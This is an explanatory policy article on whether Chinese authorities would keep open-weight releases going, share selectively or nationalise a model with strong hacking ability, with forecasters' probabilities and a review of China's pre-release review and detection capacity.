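In July 2026, four ChinaTalk writers imagined what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. They called the imagined model GLM 6.

- Continued release: Z.ai publishes the weights as usual. Security specialists then discover what the model can do, and the government starts checking later models for hacking ability.
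- Selective sharing: Ministries and state companies such as State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, get the model first. Trusted private companies follow, and the public eventually receives a weakened version.
- Nationalisation: The state keeps the full model for its own use, including cyberattacks, and partly absorbs the company. The public again gets a weakened version.

Each writer estimated how likely the scenarios were.

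| Writer | Continued release | Selective sharing | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Schneider argues that the benefits of openness are spread thinly, while the harms fall on a powerful security establishment that doesn't want others to have good hacking tools. Zakaria gives more weight to the release of Kimi K3, which went ahead without visible government scrutiny, and thinks that to stop a release, the government would first have to know how capable the model was and then reverse its public message about openness. Zhang points to China's history of secret strategic projects, such as its nuclear weapons programme. Ottinger doubts that leaders would expect state control to produce something better, since private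 companies have built such good models on their own.

Selective sharing would be difficult in China. Anthropic could give Mythos to Microsoft without much fear of helping a close competitor, but Alibaba, Tencent and even the delivery company Meituan all build models that compete with Z.ai's. Ottinger also expects that no official would want to take responsibility for the eventual release, so evaluation before release could continue indefinitely.

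Events since July most closely resemble continued release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after its short delay, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in British tests. MiniMax's plan to give M4's "Cyber" edition only to approved Chinese institutions looks more like selective sharing, but MiniMax announced it as its own decision. The forecasts could still prove right for a more capable model, and Schneider was looking two years ahead.

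*Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in The Wire China, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. It also warns that without reliable tests, officials may misjudge which models are safe to release and let a dangerous one spread worldwide. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen that China might make "the same calculation as the US" and find powerful models too dangerous to release.

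Webster accepts that the two aims conflict but warns against assuming that a crackdown must follow. He compares this to American scholars asking for years why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. Such questions start from what outsiders expect China to do. His warning has held up well since he published it in August. The CNAS argument also fits events so far, because companies have started to test, delay and weaken their models. The conflict between openness and security can grow for a long time without leading to a ban.

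### Could anyone in China detect a dangerous model in time?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most developed system for reviewing models before launch. IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026) reports that 868 services had completed its filing process by April 2026. Hogue-Spears argues in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules to control a model like Mythos.

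This is more convincing as a point about administration than about testing. The CAC's process covers public services, its published tests concentrate on political content, and a company that publishes only weights may not have to file at all. The number of services is also large. An earlier count found 611 in November 2025, so if the two counts are comparable, the CAC approved about

(868 − 611) ÷ 5 ≈ 51 services a month.

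Careful tests of hacking or biology on that scale would be expensive, though the CAC could reserve them for a few leading models.

The police have found similar limits. In December, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau described its 2026 inspections of models and services that had already filed. It stressed that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety, and found that most operators focused on making models "say fewer wrong things", according to National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau can inspect a service under its own regulations, but it carried out these inspections after launch.

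The Commerce Ministry's new registration requirement can give officials advance notice of a release, but it does not include a safety test. Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI have more relevant expertise but no known power to stop a release. They jointly wrote a framework for frontier risks, and DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in it, ChinaTechNews reports.

Officials may learn some of what they need to know through informal contacts with the laboratories. Zhang thinks the CAC is probably close enough to them to know, before a model comes out, roughly what it can do. Ottinger is less confident. Chinese researchers gave her the impression that they would make models exactly as safe as the law requires, and she notes that the people best qualified to brief the government also have a stake in the AI industry.

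Officials would also have to work quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights eleven days later. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 fourteen days after launching it. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights came out, though the tests may have taken less time. A Chinese agency could start testing earlier if companies had to hand over unreleased models. In ChinaTalk's nationalisation scenario, the CAC introduces such a rule simply by updating its filing requirements.

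For now, detection depends mostly on developers reporting what they find, as Z.ai and MiniMax did. A company that withheld dangerous results could probably publish the weights before any official had tested the model.
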